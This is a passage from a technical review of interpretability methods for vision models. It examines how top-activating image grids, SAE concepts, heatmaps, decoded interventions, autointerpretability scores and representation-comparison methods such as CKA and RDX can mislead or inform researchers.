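The lowest activation range often had no clear meaning. For 93% of the 128 units examined, the description was something like "black or blue or grey", and descriptions for untrained networks were similar. This also happened for 37% of units in the second-lowest range, but rarely in higher ranges. A jumble of images at very weak activations therefore isn't good evidence that a unit has many hidden meanings.

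La Rosa and colleagues then judged by hand whether each unit's labels were related, a judgement they warn is subjective. They counted about 85% of units as polysemantic over the full range, whereas an earlier study by Mu and Andreas had found 31% using only the highest activations. The increase may also come mostly from checking five activation ranges instead of one. If each range independently had a 31% chance of mixed labels, about 84% of units would have at least one mixed range (1 − 0.69⁵). A unit's ranges aren't independent, but the calculation shows that the count could be higher even if weak activations were no more mixed than strong ones.

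The descriptions are also rough. In the highest range, the average IoU was only 0.09, and the labels covered just 22% of the active area. The ranges divide positions rather than whole images, so one photograph can contribute to several of them. La Rosa and colleagues observed that weak activations often surround the object that causes the strong ones. A different label in a lower range may therefore describe the edge of the same response rather than a second kind of image.

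### The same unit on another dataset

A grid of top-activating images can show only what its dataset contains. The grid for the invented unit would show cars if the images came from traffic cameras and cats if they came from a pet shelter, even though the unit would be the same.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this effect in BERT, a language model from 2018. They ran sentences from four datasets through it and read the ten from each dataset that most activated each neuron. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels included characters taking objects, such as a business card, out of a case or pocket. Each set looked consistent, so someone with only one dataset would have had little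 reason to doubt that it showed what the neuron responds to.

Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the model had selected the sentences. The table gives the percentage of sets in which both found a pattern.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest activations of a neuron | 80% |
| Highest activations of a random direction | 82% |
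| At random | 14% |

On average, a neuron's top examples showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. More worryingly, the top examples for random directions also showed clear patterns, so such a pattern is poor evidence that a direction has any special role in the model.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space. Sentences on similar subjects lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction within one region are often neighbours, so they share a subject even if the direction doesn't represent it. In another dataset, the furthest sentences are a different group of neighbours. The annotators also contributed, since some found patterns much more readily than others.

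Bolukbasi and colleagues left images for later work, but images may well behave similarly. *Feature Visualization* reported that random directions in a vision model often seem interpretable, as one would expect if similar images also lie close together. However, photographs in a broad dataset such as ImageNet may differ from one another in ways that Quora questions don't, so the figure of 2.5 patterns per neuron can't be applied to vision models.

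Vision researchers have acknowledged this problem more often than they have measured it. *Activation Atlas*, which maps a million ImageNet photographs by their activations, lists dependence on the chosen images among its limitations. La Rosa and colleagues came closer to a direct test by repeating their analysis with other labelled datasets. Their general findings held, although they didn't try to make a unit's specific labels agree between datasets. Switching datasets changes both the photographs and the available labels, so this comparison can't show which of them caused a disagreement. A cleaner test would make grids for the same units from several unlabelled image collections and have people describe them, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with text.

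### Curve detectors as a counter-case

A simple interpretation based on the top images can hold across the whole range of activations, and curve detectors are the best evidence of this. *Curve Detectors* raises the possibility that a unit responds strongly to one kind of stimulus and weakly to another. To look for a second kind, the researchers sampled images at random from every activation level of unit 379, including the negative values that the network sets to zero.

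The images changed gradually as the activation fell. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the unit's feature visualisation, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat, slightly turned or imperfect in other ways. Around zero, most images had straight lines or no arcs, though a few had curves about 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. The most negative values came from curves turned even further. The idea that the unit detects curves in a particular orientation explains this whole range, and a wrong idea is much less likely to do that by chance than to match nine photographs.

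The researchers also changed the stimulus directly. When they rotated photographs that excited one curve detector, that detector's activation gradually fell and the activation of the detector for the next orientation rose. Drawn angles excited a unit most when they resembled its preferred curve, and rounding the corners raised the activation further. Colour made little difference. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the hand-built copies of these units responded much like the originals to drawn curves of different sizes and orientations.

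The match wasn't perfect. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, and many weakly activating images were still hard to label. Still, Cammarata and colleagues write that they had understood the basics of these units at first glance, although the investigation took months instead of the week they had expected.

The researchers chose to study curve detectors partly because curves are easy to draw and the units are close to the input, so their success with this family is weak evidence about the typical unit. La Rosa and colleagues judged the labels of roughly 15% of units to be related in every activation range. This gives a tentative idea of how common such consistency is, though the count is subjective and comes from a different network. InceptionV1 also has units that are related to the curve detectors but behave less regularly. Unit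 406 in layer 4a seemed to respond to upward-facing curves, with puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs from the dataset corrected this impression by showing that the unit responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

### Sampling across the range

The simplest fix is to show images from every level of activation. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton divided the range between zero and a unit's maximum into ten equal intervals and chose random examples from each. For the invented unit, two intervals would contain cats and two would contain cars, so a viewer would notice the cars immediately. But cats and cars would get equal space, so the viewer couldn't tell that cars are far more common.

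Nine images chosen at random from all 200 would reflect the proportions better, but about 4% of such samples would contain no cats. With a unit like the curve detector, whose strong activations are very rare, most random examples would activate the unit weakly and be hard to interpret. Equal intervals work better for such units, especially if the researchers also print how many images each interval contains.

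Gorton presents one SAE concept from each of five layers, and all five are readable across the range of activations. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and doesn't test the pattern systematically. Using an SAE also goes further than sampling images better, because it replaces the neurons with new units. One neuron responds to boundaries with a preference for fur on one side, and the SAE separates it into a general boundary detector and one for fur. Another neuron responds to curves in two orientations, and the SAE splits it into a detector for each orientation and one that still responds to both. When Gorton raised the penalty on active concepts, the double detector weakened and the single ones grew stronger, so the split depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

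Oikarinen and Weng replace the sample of images with a formula fitted to the whole range. A vision-language model estimates the probability that each concept is present in each image. The method then searches for up to ten concepts whose weighted sum best predicts the activation. For the invented unit, the result would be roughly

activation ≈ 9 × P(cat) + 6 × P(car)

They tested the formulas on images they hadn't used for fitting, and used a second vision-language model to judge which concepts were present. For neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.38, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.09 for MILAN. For ViT-L/32, a large vision transformer, it was 0.22, compared with 0.05 for CLIP-Dissect.

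Short descriptions evidently remain incomplete even when they cover the whole range of activations. The correlation of 0.38 is an improvement, but it accounts for only about 14% of the variation in activation. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's losses. On their scale, always using the neuron's average activation would score 0 and a perfect prediction would score 1. Their method scored 0.07 on ResNet-50, and no older method scored above about 0.02.

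### Clustering, variety and examples that don't fit

Another approach is to cluster the images and explain each group separately. La Rosa and colleagues clustered by activation, which works for the invented unit because cats and cars activate it in different ranges. If both produced activations between 5 and 10, every range would contain a mix of the two. Oikarinen and Weng object that the explanations are also hard to follow, since five descriptions with three labels each give the reader 15 concepts per unit.

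Other methods look for differences in meaning or in the unit's inputs. *PURE* (2024) separates the roles of a polysemantic unit in a vision model by tracing which earlier parts of the network contribute to each activation. It reports cleaner groups of images than methods based on activations alone, as measured with CLIP. CLIP can show whether the images in a group resemble one another, but not whether the network uses the groups differently.

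*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) separated the activations of neurons in language models into groups by meaning and refined an explanation for each group. These explanations correlated significantly better with the neurons' activations than explanations written in a single pass. This supports clustering in general, but the result needs repeating on vision models because images are harder to divide by meaning than text.

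Another option is to require variety among the examples. They must be chosen from everything that activates the unit, because the nine most varied images from the top 60 of the invented ranking would be nine different cats. Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, tried this with synthetic images, generating a separate picture of a neuron for each of several categories. For neuron 3 in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-18, the pictures included spiders, which they hadn't recognised in the top-activating photographs. But their method also rewarded each picture for resembling its category and matching a text about it. The spider picture therefore shows that a spider-like image can excite the neuron, but ordinary photographs of spiders might not.

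Examples that don't fit the apparent pattern may be the most useful addition. In *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) proposed showing people typical examples from a dataset, called prototypes, together with "criticisms", examples that the prototypes represent badly. People in their pilot study performed best when they had both, according to a reviewer's summary published by NeurIPS.

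Criticisms, the examples that a set of typical examples represents poorly, were meant to help explain datasets, but one could treat all the images that activate a unit as a dataset. If a hypothetical unit responds to both cats and cars but its grid shows only cats, the grid would need cars beside it as criticisms. A researcher could choose criticisms by writing down what the grid seems to show and then looking for images that activate the unit but contradict that description. Adding images that match the description but don't activate the unit would test whether the description is too broad.

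## Can a grid show which property of its images a unit encodes?

Suppose all nine images in a grid show a bird with spotted brown wings. The unit may respond to the spots, their spacing, brown feathers or one species of bird. Each explanation fits every image. Images from further down the ranking may not help, because they could show more birds of the same kind.

A unit that responds only to spots can still have a grid of all brown birds by chance. If 80% of spotted birds are brown, a grid of nine will be all brown about 13% of the time (0.8⁹). If 95% are brown, this rises to 63% for a grid of nine and is 28% for a grid of 25.

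Properties often occur together in collections of closely related categories, such as bird species or car models. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) show two concepts from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that are active in nearly the same parts of nearly the same images. They conclude that one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density, a difference that no grid of those images could have shown.

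### Crops, patches and heatmaps

One remedy is to show where in each image the unit is active. This is especially useful for vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into square patches and represent each patch by its own list of numbers. A 224 × 224 pixel image has 196 patches if each is 16 pixels wide, so a unit active in one patch is active in about 0.5% of the image.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that many SAE concepts in early layers are active in only a few patches per image, sometimes just one, so whole top-activating images reveal little about them. One first-layer concept responds to an L-shaped corner that lines up with a patch, but not to the same corner when it falls across several patches. A viewer could hardly discover this dependence on alignment from a grid of whole photographs.

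The researchers added the most active patches to their displays and used the displays to label about 6,600 concepts from all layers of three models. The patches made concepts in the early layers much easier to interpret, but those in the middle layers often remained difficult to interpret. Some seemed to respond to the space between two objects or to vanishing points, and many were hard to put into words.

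A heatmap keeps the whole image and colours the areas that matter. Many heatmaps are enlarged versions of a layer's activations, which is only approximate, because a position deep in the network can depend on pixels far outside the area it covers. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, avoid the approximation by changing the classifier itself. For any given image x, their network's calculation of a concept's activation reduces to a weighted sum of the pixels:

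activation = w₁(x)x₁ + w₂(x)x₂ + … + wₙ(x)xₙ

Each term is one pixel's contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the activation. But the weights depend on the image, so the sum doesn't directly predict how changing a pixel would affect the activation.

They tested whether these heatmaps help people by asking 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable concepts were on a five-point scale. For each of 200 concepts, some volunteers saw the ten top-activating images with heatmaps and others saw them without. Heatmaps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about 0.5 points on average. The largest gains were 3.0 points for a concept that responds to backgrounds and 2.5 for one that responds to upward-facing curves.

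The average gain may be inflated. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues plot it for concepts that scored 2.5 or less without heatmaps, and concepts chosen for one low score tend to score higher the next time anyway. They also split the volunteers into ten groups, so probably only about four people rated each version of a concept.

Heatmaps can also mislead about location. Gu and colleagues describe a concept known as "elsewhere" that is active on both the bird and the background of a photograph, but more weakly on the bird. Its heatmap highlights the background and seems to leave out the bird. Even a perfect heatmap can't separate properties that occupy the same pixels, such as the spots on a wing and their colour.

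### Changing a concept and decoding the image

To separate such properties, a researcher needs to change one while keeping the others fixed. Cammarata and colleagues could do this for curve detectors by drawing their own curves, but realistic feathers are much harder to draw. Gu and colleagues instead change the concept inside the model and turn the result back into an image.

Let h be the list of numbers that represents one patch, z the concept's activation there, and w the concept's direction in the SAE. To multiply the activation by γ, they replace h with

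h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

Setting γ = 1 changes nothing. If z = 5, setting γ = 0 subtracts 5w, which removes the concept, and setting γ = 2 adds 5w, which doubles it.

Gu and colleagues change the chosen concept's weight in the SAE's reconstruction of the patch, then add the resulting difference to the original patch. Because the reconstruction is a weighted sum, only the chosen concept's term changes. Using the edited reconstruction itself would introduce errors unrelated to that concept, since the SAE reconstructs the patch imperfectly.

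They edit the smallest set of patches that contains at least 80% of the concept's activation in the image, with a minimum of four. The edited patches then go through the model's last layer and into a decoder, a separate network trained to reconstruct images from the model's patch representations. The viewer compares a picture with the concept weakened to one with it strengthened. For example, the top-activating images for one concept showed birds with pale tail feathers, so the concept could have stood for the tail's colour, its pose or flight. Strengthening the concept turned the tail whiter.

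### Telling similar images apart

Gu and colleagues tested these pictures with a harder version of the two-image prediction test, using an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, in place of people. They used two vision models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, and images from ImageNet, two collections of bird photographs (NABirds and CUB) and one of car photographs. For each pairing of model and dataset, they removed SAE concepts that were active too often, never active or active largely on backgrounds, then drew 1,000 of the rest at random.

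Each concept had five pairs of test images. By the vision model's measure, the two images in a pair had to be more alike than 99% of random pairs, but the concept's activation for one had to be at most 15% of its activation for the other. A judge who had noticed only that a concept responds to birds would therefore do no better than chance.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for DINOv3. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote the one-sentence text explanation after seeing the top-activating images, which came with heatmaps. The low-activation images were those with the lowest activations.

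| Explanation | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top images and interventions | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top and low-activation images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| Top images, low-activation images and interventions | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Low-activation images helped more than anything else. Across both vision models, they raised accuracy by 3.9 to 6.9 percentage points on birds and cars, but only by about 2 on ImageNet. This is probably because a low-activation image in a bird dataset is still a bird, so it rules out every property that all birds share. On ImageNet it might be a lorry, which rules out much less. Low-activation images are also easy to find, since the researcher has already ranked the whole dataset. But two photographs of different birds differ in many ways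 at once, and Gu and colleagues accept that such images can't directly separate properties that always go together.

Interventions improved accuracy less. When the judge already had top and low-activation images, adding interventions raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of the eight combinations. Accuracy fell slightly in the eighth, ImageNet with DINOv3. In that combination, adding interventions to the top images alone lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%.

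Chance does not easily explain that drop, since the standard error of a percentage based on 5,000 pairs is about 0.6 points. Gu and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's broader categories make the right answer easier to find without interventions. This could explain a small gain, but not a loss. Their SAE for this combination reconstructed activations less accurately than the other three DINOv3 SAEs, so its directions may be less reliable.

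The exact percentages depend on the concepts tested. In two smaller experiments with 200 concepts each, again on NABirds with DINOv3, top images with heatmaps gave 70.6% accuracy in one and 63.4% in the other. The gain from adding interventions varied much less, at 1.5 and 2.0 points, compared with 1.9 in the main experiment. Marking the active area with a heatmap instead of a coloured outline had a larger effect than adding interventions, raising accuracy from 67.0% to 70.6% without any interventions.

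### What the judge and the decoder contribute

No people took part in this test. Gu and colleagues also don't report how often GPT-5.6-Terra chose correctly without any explanation, so some of its success could come from general differences between the images in a pair.

Even when interventions help the judge, they may not help it identify a property. In one of the smaller experiments, Gu and colleagues had the judge write a one-sentence description of each set of pictures and then make its choices from the sentence alone. With top and low-activation images already available, adding interventions raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9% when the judge used the pictures directly. When it used only the sentence, accuracy barely changed, from 67.3% to 67.1%. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the limited information one sentence can hold. But if the interventions had shown that a concept stood for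 white tails, the judge could easily have mentioned that in a sentence. It may instead have matched pictures by their overall appearance.

Two popular automatic scores, one based on CLIP and the other on IoU, were no help in choosing between the explanations, because both stayed almost constant while the judge's accuracy changed considerably. Gu and colleagues suspect that the models behind these scores don't recognise such fine details.

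The decoder is a more serious concern because, like the generators used for feature visualisations, it has its own image prior. Suppose nearly all the densely spotted birds in its training images were brown. If a researcher strengthened a concept that stood only for the density of spots, the decoder might add brown as well, and the viewer would again be unable to tell whether the concept stood for density or colour. Comparing the result with an unedited reconstruction controls for errors that appear in both pictures, but not for errors that the edit causes.

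Gu and colleagues tested the decoded pictures by feeding them back into the model and measuring the concept's activation again. The activation moved in the intended direction (up for pictures meant to show more of the concept, down for those meant to show less) in only 64.4% of cases. Random changes would have achieved about 50%.

The result was better, 87.0%, for concepts that describe the whole image. A ViT often has an extra list of numbers that gathers information from all the patches, and Gu and colleagues trained a separate SAE on it. The decoder can't use this list, so they find the patch concepts that most affect the target and change those together. A patch concept's score is

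σ = Σ |zq|

where q is the rate at which the target rises as a patch moves along the concept's direction, and the sum runs over the patches that matter most to the target. Multiplying by the activation z favours concepts that are actually present in the image.

Even then, decoding lost much of the change. In one comparison, the target's activation rose by 99.8 inside the model but by only 33.9 when the model processed the decoded picture. A simpler method, which moved the patches straight along the gradient, raised the activation by 342.5 inside the model, but the decoded picture lowered it by 18.5. An intervention can therefore strongly affect the model without producing a picture that shows what changed.

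### Autointerpretability scores

A written explanation can also be tested by having someone predict activations from it. The autointerpretability score (AIS) automates this, and researchers first used it for language models. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted it to images as follows:

1. Train an SAE on a vision model's patch representations.
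2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid of tiles, and have a captioning model describe the texture, shapes and colours in each tile.
3. Take ten top-activating images for a concept. Give a language model the captions and activations for five of them, with activations rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and ask it what the concept responds to.
4. Give a language model that explanation and the captions for ten other images, namely the remaining five top-activating images and five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation for each of the 160 tiles.
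5. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and a score near 0 means the explanation was useless for prediction. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions between tiles, the average score in one set-up fell from 0.354 to −0.014, which shows that the predictions depend on what the captions describe.

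An explanation with a high score may still be incomplete. For one concept, the language model's explanation was that the concept responded to green vegetation, especially leaves and grass, and this explanation scored 0.76. But the tiles the model was given included one captioned as blue sky with white clouds, which had an activation of 6, the same as a tile captioned as a green leaf. The caption may have missed something in the sky tile, or the concept may be broader than vegetation.

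The score is also weak at distinguishing between properties that often occur together. Half of the test images are random, and these usually lack both the right property and those that tend to accompany it. The explanations "spotted wings" and "brown birds" could therefore receive similar scores for the same concept. Pairs of similar images, like those Gu and colleagues used, would distinguish between the two explanations better.

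Chiaburu and colleagues compared the score with people's answers in a user study. They recruited 21 people and excluded five whose explanations were missing or very vague, leaving 16. For each of two concepts, one for branches and one for water, participants saw five images with the activations printed on the tiles, described the concept, and predicted the activations in ten other images on a scale from 0 to 2.

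Six of the 20 test images had no activation in any tile, which left 14 for the comparison. Across these, people's scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The language model also predicted better than the average participant, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water.

The correlation shows that people and the language model tended to find the same images difficult. It doesn't show that the AIS ranks concepts by how understandable people find them. Testing that would require many concepts, and the study used only two, both easy. Chiaburu and colleagues also acknowledge that captions lose visual detail and that mistakes in them carry over into every later step. A low score may therefore result from poor captions rather than an unclear concept.

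### Do the metrics for SAEs agree?

Most evaluations of vision SAEs use quicker measures that need neither captions nor people. Chiaburu and colleagues calculated six of these measures and the AIS for 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three SAE designs, three vision models and three datasets.

| Metric | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R² | How accurately the SAE reconstructs activations (1 is perfect) | 0.89–0.99 |
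| Sparsity | Share of concepts active for a patch | 0.008–0.50 |
| Coherence | Similarity between the two most similar concept directions | 0.21–1.00 |
| OOD score | How far the directions lie from the model's real activations | 0.59–0.87 |
| Connectivity | Share of concept pairs that are ever active in the same image | 0.56–1.00 |
| Monosemanticity score | How similar the images that activate a concept are | 0.0004–0.11 |
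| AIS | How well a written explanation predicts activations | 0.02–0.43 |

All the SAEs reconstructed activations well, but their AIS values ranged from near zero to moderate. Only three of the 21 pairs of metrics had an absolute correlation above 0.6, and these were the pairs formed by sparsity, coherence and the OOD score. The relation between sparsity and coherence was the opposite of what the theory behind SAEs would suggest, because the sparser SAEs had more directions that were nearly duplicates. The AIS and the monosemanticity score, the two metrics meant to measure interpretability most directly, did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other metric.

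The disagreement between the scores can change which units rank higher. On bird photographs, Chiaburu and colleagues compared the neurons in the last layer of DINOv2 with concepts from an SAE. The SAE concepts had the higher AIS (0.35 against 0.28), but the neurons had the higher monosemanticity score (0.060 against 0.050).

Part of this disagreement may come from the formula they used for the monosemanticity score:

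MS = Σ aᵢaⱼSᵢⱼ / (n(n − 1))

Here the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different images, aᵢ is the concept's activation for image i on a scale from 0 to 1, Sᵢⱼ is the similarity of images i and j, and n is the number of images. Dividing by the number of pairs, instead of by the sum of the weights aᵢaⱼ, penalises rare concepts. A concept that is fully active for 1% of images and inactive for the rest would score only about 0.0001 (0.01²), even if all the images that activate it were identical. A unit that is weakly active for nearly all images could easily score higher.

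The choice of SAEs also limits the result. Each SAE had 12,288 concepts, of which about half were active for each patch in one design and a fifth (roughly 2,450) in another. The vision models represent a patch with at most 768 numbers, so both designs used more active concepts than there were numbers to explain. Only the third design, with up to 100 active concepts per patch, was sparse in the usual sense. For comparison, Gu and colleagues allowed 32 on average. Sparsity also barely varied within a design, so the correlations with sparsity are essentially comparisons between three designs. The study is good evidence that these metrics can't replace one another, but much weaker evidence about how interpretable a typical vision SAE is.

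### Are SAE concepts simple?

Researchers often present SAE concepts as simpler than neurons. This claim has some support if "simpler" means easier for people to interpret. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the researchers and 16 non-experts rated displays of neurons and SAE concepts without knowing which was which. Both groups found the SAE concepts more interpretable in every layer. However, they were rating whether they could see a meaning in each display, and a grid of spotted brown wings would score well whether the concept stood for spots, brown or wings.

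A stronger claim, that each concept stands for a single property, is usually based on how SAEs work. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that sparsity and distinct directions may be necessary for concepts that humans can understand, but can't guarantee them.

Training for sparsity can even favour concepts that combine properties. An SAE with separate concepts for spots and for brown feathers needs two active concepts to represent a spotted brown wing, but an SAE with one concept for the combination needs only one. Training therefore rewards merging the two properties when they nearly always occur together. The merged concept would have a very consistent grid, and neither a heatmap nor low-activation images of plain white birds would reveal the mixture. Images of a spotted white wing and a plain brown one would be much more informative, if the dataset has any.

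## Can two different models produce the same image grids?

Researchers also use pictures to compare networks. If a unit in one network has much the same feature visualisation or image grid as a unit in another, they might infer, perhaps wrongly, that both networks have learned the same thing.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues propose that analogous features form in different models and for different tasks, and that similar weights connect them. They call this universality. If they are right, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and look for the same entries in each new network. If the claim is mostly wrong, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that nobody replaces them every year.

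The essay illustrates the claim with curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from four classifiers: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. A couple of simple features also seemed to form in networks trained on Places365 instead of ImageNet. Olah and colleagues suspect universality is true, but call their evidence "anecdotal" and leave open whether these features are typical or exceptional.

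### What matching pictures leave open

Two unrelated units would almost never have the same nine top photographs out of more than a million, so a match is good evidence that the same images excite both. Universality also requires the units to respond alike to ordinary images, which matching grids don't establish. Geirhos and colleagues proved that two units can have the same strongest and weakest inputs and still differ greatly on other images.

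A grid also depends only on the order of the activations. Suppose a unit in one network has an activation a between 0 and 1 for each image, and a unit in another network has the activation a³. Both units rank the images identically, so their grids match even if researchers add images from the middle of the ranking. But an image that gives the first unit an activation of 0.5 gives the second only 0.125. If the next neuron in each network responds only to activations of at least 0.3, the image will affect the next neuron only in the first network.

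Detectors for different but correlated features can also produce similar grids. Olah and colleagues give the example of a detector for fur texture and a sophisticated detector for dogs' bodies, which could respond to nearly the same photographs, although the fur detector would also respond to a fur coat. Using the same method can add to the resemblance, since pictures made with the same image prior or chosen from the same dataset will have some things in common regardless of which networks are used.

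Better evidence would require studying several features carefully in one network, then showing that other networks contain the same features, not merely correlated ones, and that the same pattern of weights connects them. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 have been studied carefully, but for the other networks the essay offers little evidence beyond the resemblance.

### Comparing whole layers with one number

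Networks can also be compared without any pictures. A similarity score takes the activations that two networks produce for the same images and reduces the comparison to one number. A common choice is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold the activations of the two networks, with one row per image, and subtract each column's average from that column. The linear version of CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

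where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that one set of activations is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other, and 0 means that no activation in one network is linearly related to any in the other.

Two networks can have a high CKA score even when one encodes something the other doesn't. Suppose a layer in one network outputs two numbers for each photograph of a pet. The first is 3 for dogs and −3 for cats, and the second is 1 for long hair and −1 for short hair. A second network outputs only the first number. If the four combinations of species and hair length are equally common, the CKA is 81/(√82 × 9) ≈ 0.994, although the second network can't distinguish long hair from short hair.

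In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) argue that such scores give useful coarse information but don't help people understand the finer differences between models. Image grids ought to do better, since they show what each model encodes. Kondapaneni and colleagues tested whether they do.

### Two checkpoints with nearly identical grids

They trained a small two-layer network on the 3s, 5s and 8s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and kept two checkpoints, copies of the network saved at different times. The early checkpoint classified 94% of the digits correctly and the final one 98%, so the early one made about three times as many mistakes.

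They extracted three concepts from each checkpoint with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), a form of dictionary learning that allows no negative numbers in the directions or the weights. For each concept, they made a grid of the nine images with the largest weights. The grids for the two checkpoints were almost the same, and a viewer could not have told from them that one checkpoint was better, let alone which one.

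Both grids showed 5s, but the weights differed. Each checkpoint had a concept that was most active for 5s and weakly active for 3s and 8s. The weak activations were lower in the final checkpoint, so its concept separated 5s from the other digits more cleanly. According to Kondapaneni and colleagues, the differences were in the small, noisy weights of images that the early checkpoint was less certain about, and a grid of the top images leaves those images out.

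K-means also gave nearly identical grids. It represents each group by the images closest to the group's centre, and these tend to be clear digits that both checkpoints handle well. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) did produce different grids, but the early checkpoint's grids looked less mixed than the final checkpoint's, so a viewer might have taken the weaker model for the better one. Kondapaneni and colleagues attribute this to random variation in the concepts that an SAE finds.

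Looking up how each model represents a particular image doesn't solve the problem. One ordinary-looking 5 was represented as a weighted sum of concepts whose grids showed strange 5s, strange 8s and normal 8s. To tell the models apart, a viewer would have to add up the grids mentally for each one and notice a small discrepancy. Concepts with a single clear meaning would help less than one might hope, since most images contain several concepts.

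The two checkpoints come from the same training run, so unsurprisingly both have a concept for 5s, as the grids correctly show. The experiment also put the older methods at a disadvantage by limiting them to three concepts. SAEs normally have far more, and some of the extra concepts might have picked out the ambiguous digits, though the viewer would then have had more grids to inspect. Still, the result shows that matching grids do not guarantee matching models, at least for small sets of grids.

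### A bird model without "spotted wing"

In a second experiment, Kondapaneni and colleagues controlled exactly how two representations differed. They used a concept bottleneck model, which scores an image on a list of properties chosen by people and then classifies it from those scores alone. Their model scored bird photographs on 112 properties. They treated the scores as the model's representation of an image, and made a second representation by deleting the score for "spotted wing".

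A version of NMF that accepts negative activations gave five grids for each representation. The grids showed groups such as yellow birds, seabirds and black birds. The two sets of grids were indistinguishable, and no grid was related to spotted wings.

That is unsurprising, since five concepts can't cover 112 properties and will tend to capture the broadest differences between birds. Deleting one score also leaves 111 others, some of which probably correlate with spotted wings. The grids could therefore be a fair summary of each representation and still be useless for telling the two apart.

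### How RDX looks for disagreement

Kondapaneni and colleagues propose a method, also called Representational Difference Explanations (RDX), that examines both models before choosing any images. Methods that extract concepts from each model separately and match them afterwards can also reveal differences, but only as a by-product. RDX looks for groups of images that model A treats as similar and model B does not:

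1. Run both models on the same images. Within each model, measure the distance between the representations of every pair of images.
2. Replace the distances with ranks. Let Aᵢⱼ be the position of image j when model A's other images are sorted by their distance from image i, so the nearest image has rank 1. Define Bᵢⱼ in the same way for model B. Ranks are comparable even if one model's activations are much larger than the other's.
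3. Compute the locally biased difference, Gᵢⱼ = tanh(γ(Aᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ) / min(Aᵢⱼ, Bᵢⱼ)). The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and γ sets how quickly it reaches the ends. A negative value means that the two images are closer in A.
4. Convert each difference into an affinity, Fᵢⱼ = exp(−βGᵢⱼ), and average Fᵢⱼ with Fⱼᵢ. The affinity is high if the images are close in A and far apart in B.
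5. Divide the images into groups by spectral clustering, which tries to separate them where the affinities are low while keeping the groups reasonably balanced in size. To get m grids, make m + 1 groups and discard the one with the lowest average affinity.
6. In each remaining group, add up every image's affinities with the k images it has the highest affinity with. Show the image with the largest total, together with those k images. For a grid of nine, k is 8.

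Swapping A and B gives grids for the opposite question, namely which images only model B treats as similar.

The division in step 3 makes the difference "locally biased". Suppose one pair of images has rank 500 in A and 600 in B, while another has rank 1 in A and 101 in B. Both ranks change by 100, but the first change is trivial because the images are far apart in both models. The second matters more because the images are nearest neighbours in A but are not close in B. Dividing by the smaller rank gives −100/500 = −0.2 for the first pair and −100/1 = −100 for the second. The table shows the steps from these values to the affinity before averaging, with γ = 0.1 and β = 5, which are values the researchers used.

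| Rank in A | Rank in B | Difference divided by smaller rank | G | Affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 600 | −0.2 | −0.02 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 101 | −100 | −1.00 | 148 |
| 1 | 11 | −10 | −0.76 | 45 |
| 101 | 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.007 |

An affinity near 1 means that the models agree, or that the images are not similar in either model. The pair with ranks 1 and 101 has an affinity more than 130 times as high as that of the pair with ranks 500 and 600, so it influences the clusters far more.

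The third row shows a possible weakness. If a dataset has dozens of near-identical photographs, tiny changes in distance could move an image from first place to eleventh, and RDX would treat this as a substantial disagreement. Adding up affinities over several images makes such accidents less likely to determine a grid, but step 6 selects the largest totals, which favours accidents that coincide.

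### Recovering the known differences

On the digits, RDX found differences that the older methods had missed. The images that only the early checkpoint treated as similar included mixtures of 3s, 5s and 8s written in certain styles. Among the grids of images that only the final checkpoint treated as similar, two contained 3s and one contained 5s, all difficult examples that this checkpoint grouped correctly.

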